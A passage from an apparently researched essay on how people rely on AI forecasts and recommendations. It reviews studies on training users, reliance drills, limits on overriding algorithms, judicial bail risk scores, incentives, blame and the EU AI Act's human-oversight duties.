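One reply is to show the forecast at the end. Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful once people have done their own reasoning. This resembles the two-stage process, except that the person has help while forming her first judgement.

Another approach is to separate the forecast from the recommendation. The AI could tell an investor that a share has a 60% chance of rising, and list the evidence, without telling her whether to buy. Miller includes probabilities among the things an evaluative tool might show, though he warns that people may fixate on the most likely option. That risk seems worth taking for a share price, because the probability lets her apply her own threshold for buying.

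## Training people when feedback is late or noisy

An investor who applies her own threshold for buying must still decide whether to believe the AI when it gives a share a 60% chance of rising. People usually learn how good an adviser is by taking its advice and seeing what happens. This takes a very long time with share prices, so some researchers have tried to teach people directly.

Such training assumes that a short session can teach people something about an AI that will still be true of the one they later use. It also assumes that correcting people's beliefs will change what they do, but the evidence for that is weak.

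### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose our investor knows that she is right 55% of the time, and wants to find out whether an AI that is right 60% of the time is better than she is. By the usual statistical standard, she should accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of scored forecasts she needs is then

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.975 + 0.412}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 770$$

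where $p_0$ is 0.55, $p_1$ is 0.60, and the constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At one forecast a week, 770 outcomes take almost 15 years. If she also has to estimate her own accuracy from the same record, she needs about 1,500, assuming that she and the AI make their mistakes independently. If the AI were right 90% of the time, a dozen or so would do.

She doesn't have to wait for statistical proof, because she can follow whichever of them has the better record so far. But after a year of weekly forecasts, there is still a 22% chance that the AI will have been right less than 55% of the time, and a 9% chance that it will have been right no more than half the time. If she reacts to visible errors as people in the algorithm-aversion experiments did, she may give up on the AI long before then.

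Following 20 shares a week would speed this up, though not twentyfold, because one piece of news can move many prices at once. If the correlation between any two of a week's forecasts being right is 0.1, the 20 forecasts provide about as much information as seven independent ones, and she needs a little over two years. She may well be using a different AI by then. If the developer replaces the model every six months, she sees only 26 weeks of outcomes for each version, and the old version's record may not reliably predict how well the new one will do.

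Delay makes this worse. If a lender has to wait five years to learn whether borrowers repay, the model that assessed them will probably no longer be in use. Some outcomes never appear. A lender can't see whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. A decision can also change the outcome. If a doctor treats a patient because an AI predicts that she will get worse, and the treatment works, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The investor's case is easier because she can see next week's price whether or not she buys.

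### What people learn from feedback

Researchers have rarely studied how people learn from the outcomes of decisions they make with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of such decisions, in which only six studies told participants how their decisions had turned out. It adds that people learn well when feedback is accurate and prompt and the task contains cues that predict the outcome, but badly when feedback is noisy or late.

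Some feedback does seem necessary. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students talked to AI assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or mixed. When they got feedback after each conversation, their reliance on the helpful and unhelpful assistants gradually diverged. In a second experiment without feedback, reliance did not change systematically with repeated exposure. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also gave no feedback and found no learning on average. It proposes giving people feedback on the AI's accuracy, or on both the AI's and their own, to find out which of the two they can learn.

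Feedback helped much less in a task closer to forecasting. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) cites work led by Green that gave people feedback on individual risk assessments of borrowers and defendants. The feedback had almost no effect. People couldn't evaluate their own accuracy and didn't adjust their reliance to the accuracy they observed.

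### Telling people the AI's accuracy

If people can't learn an AI's accuracy from experience, the simplest remedy is to tell them. In the same paper, He and colleagues tested this with 281 people, who decided whether to approve ten loan applications before and after seeing an AI's advice. Some saw only the advice. Others also read that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third group read this along with an analogy that likened the AI's reliability to, for example, that of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

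Neither the stated accuracy nor the analogies changed how much people relied on the AI. The share of right decisions was 54% with advice alone, 55% with the stated accuracy and 48% with the analogies, so the analogies seem to have made decisions worse. In a second experiment, 248 people each saw several analogies, which again didn't make their reliance more appropriate.

The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, whereas 20 people in a pilot study without AI were right only 43% of the time. Most participants would therefore have done better by following all of its advice. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own ability, which would explain why a figure they understood didn't influence them. But the main experiment didn't ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so this explanation is untested.

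The paper also describes earlier work by Yin and colleagues, in which people used an AI to help predict whether someone would want a second date. Telling them the AI was 60% or 70% accurate made no difference to their reliance on it, while figures of 90% and 95% raised reliance somewhat. Seeing the AI's actual performance halfway through cancelled out the effect of the stated figure. In a noisy market, that would mean disregarding a long record in favour of a short one. An AI that is right 60% of the time has about a one in four chance of getting 10 or fewer of its first 20 forecasts right.

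### Teaching people about their own mistakes

A tutorial could correct people's estimates of their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested one on 249 people, who answered logic questions before and after seeing an AI's advice. Everyone answered six questions, then four, then six more. For half of the participants, the middle four were a tutorial that showed the right answers and explained the error in any wrong answer.

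People who had overestimated their score on the first six questions relied on the AI less than the others did. Among those whose estimates had been wrong in either direction, the average error fell after the tutorial from 1.7 questions to 1.1. The effects on their decisions went in opposite directions:

| First estimate of own score | Right answers before tutorial | Right answers after tutorial |
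|---|---|---|
| Too high (50 people) | 46% | 51% |
| Too low (37 people) | 73% | 55% |

The researchers conclude that the tutorial helped people who overestimated themselves and may have hurt those who underestimated themselves, perhaps by making them feel superior to the AI. Chance could also produce this pattern, because six questions are a very noisy test. Someone who is right 60% of the time will get two or fewer right in 18% of such tests, and five or six right in 23%. An unlucky first round is likely to put someone in the "too high" group, because their score falls short of their estimate, and a lucky one is likely to put them in the "too low" group. Both groups' scores will tend to move back towards their usual level in the next round, with or without a tutorial.

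The table includes only people who had the tutorial, so it can't separate these explanations. Comparing the randomly assigned groups can help separate them, and that comparison showed no significant effect of the tutorial on accuracy or reliance, so I would not conclude that tutorials harm modest people. These questions also all had fixed answers that the tutorial could explain. A share forecast can turn out wrong even if the investor made no mistake, and telling her that she was wrong could teach her to doubt a sound judgement.

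*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that brings these studies together, concludes that people can rely too much on an AI when they misjudge it and too little when they misjudge themselves. This is plausible, but correcting either misjudgment has so far done little to improve people's decisions.

### Looking for the AI's weak spots

General facts about accuracy also don't tell people which advice to reject. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether people could learn this by debugging the AI. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, in two rounds of ten. Between the rounds, most examined eight of the AI's predictions, corrected its highlighting of suspicious words, and said whether each prediction was right, with feedback each time. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

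The debugging exercise didn't help. Accuracy among the people who did it fell from 67% to 63%. Before the exercise, when they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 38% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Afterwards, those rates were 30% and 39%, so if anything they were worse at telling good advice from bad.

One likely reason is that the AI was wrong on half of the debugging examples, although it was right on eight out of ten reviews in the rounds themselves. People already thought it was right only about six times in ten, and the exercise gave them no reason to raise that estimate. But the change between rounds did not differ significantly between the debugging groups and the control group, so tiredness or harder reviews could also explain the decline.

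Training material for forecasts could mislead people in the same way. If a course for investors consists mainly of an AI's famous failures, the investors will learn that the AI fails often, which may be false, and that its failures are easy to see, although they are usually easy to see only in hindsight.

### Onboarding

The best result comes from training that told people where an AI was likely to fail. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built the lessons from data:

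1. They recorded how people did a task with and without the AI.
2. An algorithm grouped similar cases and looked for groups in which people would do better by changing how they used the AI.
3. A language model described each group in words, such as uncongested highways at night, and refined the description using examples that didn't fit it.
4. New users tried a case from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then saw the description, more examples, and advice on whether to use the AI for such cases.

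The experiments tested this on two tasks: judging whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each version of the road task had about 50 participants. Some people saw the advice on screen while deciding, either with or without the lessons.

| What people had | Right answers, traffic lights | Right answers, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 52.8% |
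| AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI with advice on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI with both | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| *AI alone* | *79.0%* | *72.9%* |

On the traffic-light task, people who had the lessons did better than people who used the AI without them. Their average was also higher than that of people or the AI alone, which is a rare sign of complementarity. The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions, possibly because the AI's written explanations already showed when it was unsure. An earlier version asked people to describe the groups themselves, and only half succeeded, which suggests that people need to be told the pattern.

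Both tasks had fixed answers, and the method would be much harder to use on share prices. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time on every kind of share, and a developer sorts 1,000 of its past forecasts into ten groups of 100. The chance that the AI was right on 50 or fewer forecasts in at least one group is about one in four. An algorithm that searches through many possible groupings will find such flukes even more easily, and investors trained on them would learn to ignore forecasts that are as good as the rest. The developer would have to check each pattern on new outcomes before teaching it.

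A lesson based on how the AI works is safer than one based on a pattern in its results. For example, if the AI doesn't use takeover news, an investor can learn this on her first day. Work by Chiang and colleagues, cited in the logic-question study, supports this approach. A brief lesson on how performance can vary between kinds of data reduced over-reliance on the AI in cases unlike those in its training data. Such cases involve epistemic uncertainty, the kind that should make the investor give the AI less weight.

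Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, combined displays of the AI's uncertainty with guidance on what people and the AI are each good at. In their preregistered study, the displays alone were no better than plain recommendations. When the guidance was added, people were significantly better at keeping a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, and their overall performance improved somewhat. The overall improvement is the more important result, because someone who ignored the AI would also keep all their right answers. It makes sense that guidance about both people and the AI would work better than a display of the AI's uncertainty alone, since the decision to follow advice depends on how the two compare.

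### Planting errors on purpose

The effect of a single lesson may wear off. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes continuing practice, modelled on the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes its AI give a person worse advice than she would have come up with alone, then checks whether she follows it. In the paper's example, a hidden instruction makes a chatbot diagnose the wrong heart condition and give a convincing explanation. People who miss the error might first get a warning, then a course if they keep missing such errors.

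Under the proposal, the organisation has to be able to stop a drill before it does harm, and should debrief people afterwards so that they don't become too suspicious of the AI. In some settings, such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

Drills with planted errors give prompt, clear feedback, which markets don't. But the error has to be one that a person could find. If the organisation reverses a forecast from "rise" to "fall", and the original had a 60% chance of being right, the reversed forecast still has a 40% chance. An investor who sees nothing wrong with it has only guessed wrong. It would be fairer to plant a false fact, such as a competitor's orders in place of the company's own, or last year's interest rate in place of the current one. The drill would then test whether she checks the facts behind a forecast, which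 she can do before anyone knows the price.

If passing a drill only requires reporting every planted error, someone who reports every piece of advice as wrong will pass. A drill should also count how much good advice people reject, especially since frequent drills may teach them to expect more errors than the AI makes.

Hunter and colleagues report no experimental test of drills, but a related study provides some evidence. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers while 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who let more errors through tended to skip the instructions and copy whole passages, while those who caught more read the task carefully and edited what they pasted. These are only correlations, and the time limits were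 set so that people needed the chatbot. Still, a trainer could see habits like these straight away and comment on them without waiting for an outcome.

### Scoring many forecasts

Drills can teach people to check facts, but not how sure to be once the facts are right. For that, the investor could write down a probability for every forecast and later work out its Brier score, the squared-gap measure from the house-price experiment, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. If she gives a share a 70% chance of rising, her score is

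$$\text{price rises: } (0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$$
$$\text{price falls: } (0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$$

and lower is better. A single score is nearly useless as feedback. Suppose a share's true chance of rising is 60%. One forecaster says 60% and another, who is overconfident, says 90%. If the price rises, the overconfident one gets the better score (0.01 against 0.16), and this happens six times out of ten. So anyone who judges them by one outcome will usually prefer the wrong forecaster.

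Over many such forecasts, the averages settle down. If the true chance is $c$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$(q-c)^2 + c(1-c)$$

The first term is the penalty for being wrong about the odds. The second is unavoidable noise, which is the same for both forecasters. The honest forecaster averages 0.24 and the overconfident one 0.33. After 100 independent forecasts, the overconfident forecaster has less than a one in a thousand chance of still being ahead.

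Scoring helps reveal large mistakes, but separating two nearly equal advisers still takes 770 outcomes. If our investor says "90%" when she is right 60% of the time, she will probably discover this within 20 such forecasts by counting how many come true. She can get more outcomes by also scoring forecasts for shares she never buys. Scoring the AI on the same shares would let her compare its accuracy with her own, which stated accuracy alone doesn't allow. The comparison is fair only if she writes down her own probability before she sees the AI's.

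None of the training studies described here gave people scores of this kind, so their effect on reliance is unknown.

### Does the training carry over?

Nearly all the evidence on training comes from tasks with known answers. Some of what people learn from these tasks should help with forecasts, such as checking the AI's inputs or remembering what information it lacks. Other lessons could do harm. For example, someone who has spent an hour catching planted errors may conclude that careful people can always spot bad advice. They may then start rejecting good forecasts that merely look doubtful, and it could take them years to notice the harm.

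Knowing more about AI also does not necessarily lead people to rely on it more appropriately. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a test in which five three-minute videos improved people's knowledge of AI and their confidence in using it, compared with a control group that spent the same amount of time. But the loan experiment showed that people can understand a fact about an AI and still not act on it.

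No study here seems to have followed people long enough to tell whether the effects of training last. The logic-question experiment took about half an hour and the debugging experiment about 50 minutes, and both measured effects straight after training. A longer study is feasible because researchers can pool outcomes from many investors, though no single investor could collect enough. With about 9,400 independent forecasts from trained people and as many from untrained people, a study could detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 62%. If each person made one forecast a week for six months, that would take about 360 people in each group, and more if they all forecast the same shares.

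## Limits on overriding, incentives and legal duties

Training is meant to change what people know about an AI. An organisation can instead set how far a person may depart from the AI's forecast, what she gains or loses by being right or wrong, and who is accountable for the result. Lawmakers can also require that someone have the power to overrule the AI.

Limiting people's ability to override an AI assumes that the AI is the better forecaster and that people seldom have important information that it lacks. Paying people for accuracy assumes that they would use advice better if they tried harder. A legal duty of oversight assumes that people with the power to overrule an AI can tell when they should.

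### Letting people adjust a forecast slightly

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could slightly change its forecasts. In the main task, participants read nine facts about each of 20 American high-school students and estimated each student's percentile on a standardised maths test. They learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before seeing any of its forecasts, they chose whether their bonus would depend on the model or on their own estimates.

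Some participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it. Others could move every forecast by a few points, or change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked.

| Study | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: maths results (288 people) | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2: US states ranked by air passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
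| 3: maths results (816 people) | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | – |

*Share of participants who chose to use the model.*

People wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly cared how much, and they didn't use all they had. In the third study, those who could move forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved them by five on average.

Accuracy improved in both maths studies, but mainly because more people used the model. There is little sign that their adjustments made its forecasts more accurate. In a fourth study, people chose a method after a first round of ten forecasts. Those who adjusted the model by up to ten percentiles were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used it unchanged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who could change it freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored it by 24.5. In the air-passenger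 task, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount chose the model far more often than people who couldn't change any, but were no more accurate.

Small adjustments do little harm because moving a forecast by $d$ in a direction unrelated to its error raises the expected squared error by only $d^2$. An average error of 17.5 percentiles means an average squared error of at least 306, so moving every forecast by two percentiles adds about 1% at most, while moving every forecast by ten could add a third.

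A tight limit also blocks large corrections, which may be the only ones worth making. Dietvorst and colleagues cite work by Fildes and colleagues on supply-chain companies, where experts improved an algorithm's forecasts only when they made large adjustments. Suppose our investor's AI forecasts a price of 100 pence, but a takeover rumour gives her good reason to expect 130. With a two-pence limit, she could raise the forecast only to 102. She would do better if she could change a few forecasts by any amount, as long as she saved those changes for shares with such rumours.

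The students' results were already on record, but participants couldn't work them out from nine facts, so the maths task is closer to predicting an uncertain outcome than most tasks in this field are.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail decisions provide evidence from outside the laboratory about outcomes that have not yet happened. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a released defendant may miss a court date or be arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

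A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. By this measure, judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

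The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, though far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to have been in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warnings from the officers who prepared the reports. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

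These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had little information of their own to add. More judges might beat an algorithm in a court where they question the defendant before deciding, though they would also face more distractions.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved. This gap matters a great deal. Depending on whether one assumes that none or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrow this down in three steps:

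1. They take all the defendants whom the algorithm would release at a given cutoff.
2. They compare how different judges treated this group. Which judge hears a case depends largely on chance once the time of the arrest is taken into account, so each judge should see similar defendants.
3. They plot judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free.

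For example, suppose judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct among 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 14%. Extending the line to 100% gives a rate of 16% for the whole group, which is the estimate for the algorithm. If a judge releases the same share of all defendants as the algorithm would and has a misconduct rate of 18%, that rate is two percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

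The method assumes that the trend line continues in the same direction beyond the data. That seems reasonable here, because many judges released nearly everyone in the groups concerned. The method also assumes that judges care only about preventing misconduct, as the law there requires. If some judges pursue other aims, their disregard for the law may look like a lack of skill.

### A randomised test in Wisconsin

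*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, and the interim data cover 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them and 25% when the judge had, according to counts in the paper's preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Seeing the recommendations did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

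The random assignment gets round the missing outcomes. A decision is wrong if the judge releases someone without bail who goes on to offend, or requires bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe mistakes about bail that wasn't needed, but their share can be written as a difference:

$$\text{share of wrong decisions} = m + (b - g)$$

Here $m$ is the share of arrestees who were released without bail and offended, and $g$ is the share who were released without bail and behaved. The unknown $b$ is the share of all arrestees who would behave if released without bail. Random assignment made the two groups of cases alike, so $b$ is the same in both and cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's mistakes from the other's.

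The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations without improving outcomes. There was new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues suggest this was because the tool was poor at distinguishing risky people from safe ones, and because bail itself changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If so, even perfect use of perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime, and the unchanged outcomes are weak evidence of how well the judges relied on the tool.

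Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Their comparison differs from that of Angelova and colleagues, who held the release rate fixed and found what looks like the reverse. The Wisconsin tool's recommendations, by contrast, were harsher than the judge's decisions. Both results can hold, because an algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too readily.

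In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the mostly American research and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They find no evidence of over-reliance, and cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the influence of recommendations declined over time. Frequent overrides suggest that judges aren't accepting scores blindly, but in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges would have done better to override less.

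### Paying people to be right

Experimenters often pay so little that participants have little reason to care about the answer. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tried to create pressure by presenting pay as something to lose. They asked people to spot fake hotel reviews before and after seeing an AI's answer, and analysed results from 85 participants. About half were promised a fixed payment. The others could receive a bonus of up to $2 for eight "high stakes" reviews, losing $0.80 for each mistake, and up to $1 for eight "low stakes" reviews, losing $0.10 for each mistake.

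In Haduong and Smith's study, people offered bonuses at high stakes switched to the AI's answer when it was right more often than people on fixed pay did, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. At low stakes, people offered bonuses were worse at rejecting wrong answers. The effects were tiny, and overall accuracy was 49% with the bonuses and 48% without. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure makes reliance more appropriate, but I doubt it helped much because accuracy barely changed.

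The scheme may also have been too harsh to motivate anyone who understood it. Participants lost the entire high-stakes bonus after three mistakes, so a person guessing at random had only about a 14% chance of keeping any of it.

These questions had fixed answers, as did the film questions in the "I don't know" experiments, where most of the AI's influence remained even when people were paid for accuracy. Financial incentives can make our investor more attentive, but they don't help her identify which of an AI's forecasts will fail. They can also change which mistakes she tries to avoid.

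### Who gets the blame?

If other people will judge a decision by its result, the person making it may choose whatever is easiest to defend. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong.

Suppose a fund employs our investor, and she thinks the AI's forecast has a chance $q$ of being right. She will suffer blame $B_f$ if she follows it and it is wrong, and $B_o$ if she overrides it and it was right. Her expected blame is $(1-q)B_f$ for following and $q\,B_o$ for overriding, so she will override only if

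$$q < \frac{B_f}{B_f + B_o}$$

If her boss blames her equally for a failed override and for following a wrong forecast, she overrides whenever the AI is more likely to be wrong than right, as she should. If her boss blames her three times as much for a failed override, she overrides only when $q$ is below 25%. In the earlier example of 100 shares, she would then follow the AI even on the 40 with takeover rumours, where it had a 40% chance of being right, and get 64 right on average instead of 72. If her boss instead blames her three times as much for following a wrong forecast, because "the computer told me to" is no excuse, the threshold rises to 75%. She would then reject every forecast with a 60% chance of being right, and be right on only 40% of those shares on average.

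*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides field evidence that fits this account. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges already had the scores, so the main change was the recommendation, but the new policy also made judges consider the scores, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, although the recommendation gave judges no new information about them.

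Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad result with whoever designed the recommendation. The data don't measure blame directly, and some judges may instead have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted.

Blame is especially uneven in bail decisions. Judges may read in the newspaper about a crime committed by someone they released, but they never find out that someone they detained was harmless. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The rise in how often judges followed the algorithm could therefore be mistaken for evidence that public scrutiny had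 improved their reliance on it.

### Judging the process or the result

One remedy is to hold people accountable for how they decide. Whether the price rose or fell, a manager would ask what our investor knew, whether she checked the facts behind the forecast, and why she followed or rejected it. This matches the decision-theoretic definition of appropriate reliance, which also does not depend on luck.

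The most relevant experiment, however, favours holding people accountable for results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than people accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning did make people better at sharing useful knowledge.

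The tournament's outcomes were unpredictable, though it didn't test reliance on AI. Its forecasters answered many questions over those ten months, so luck had time to average out. Luck doesn't average out for a judge whom the public blames for one release, or an investor whose boss blames her for one trade. Accountability for results therefore makes most sense for people who make many similar forecasts and are scored on all of them. Someone who makes a few large decisions a year is better judged on how they make them.

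Judging staff by their process can still favor following the AI, because that may be the easiest process to defend. A company that requires written reasons only for overrides discourages overriding, just as heavier blame for overrides does. Asking for a short reason whether staff follow or override the AI would avoid this.

### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include certain systems that help judges apply the law or help lenders assess whether people can repay. An app that forecasts share prices for private investors would probably not count. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

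- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a stop.

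Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

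Article 14 warns about over-reliance but doesn't mention under-reliance. An organisation that acted on the warning might encourage staff to override the AI more often, but more overrides would have made decisions worse in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

### What could an inspector check?

An inspector can confirm that a judge or loan officer has the power to override an AI and has learned about automation bias. Showing that they use that power well is much harder, because one bad result doesn't prove that an override was a mistake.

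The override rate doesn't show whether staff are relying on an AI appropriately. Staff who never override it may not be paying attention, or they may have sensibly concluded that they have no information the AI lacks. In the bail study, the better and worse judges overrode at similar rates.

Even with a long record, it is hard to tell whether an individual does better than an algorithm. The 62 judges heard about 610 cases each and released 83% of defendants. If 16% of those released misbehave, the margin of error around one judge's misconduct rate is about three percentage points, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges did better than the algorithm, but their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which ones. A bank with one loan officer and a few dozen overrides a year has far too little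 data to tell whether that officer does better than the algorithm.

An inspector could instead check things that people can know when they decide. Staff could record a reason for each override before the outcome is known, and the inspector could check whether the AI already had that information and whether similar information has predicted outcomes in the past. A takeover rumour might pass this test, while an out-of-state address would have failed it in the bail study. Planting false facts, as reliance drills do, could show whether staff check the information the AI was given.

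An organisation could test whether oversight improves decisions overall by copying the Wisconsin trial and hiding the AI's advice in a random share of cases, so that it can compare people with advice to people without it. To test whether people's overrides beat the AI's own recommendations, it would need a method like the one in the bail study, and probably records pooled from many courts or lenders.
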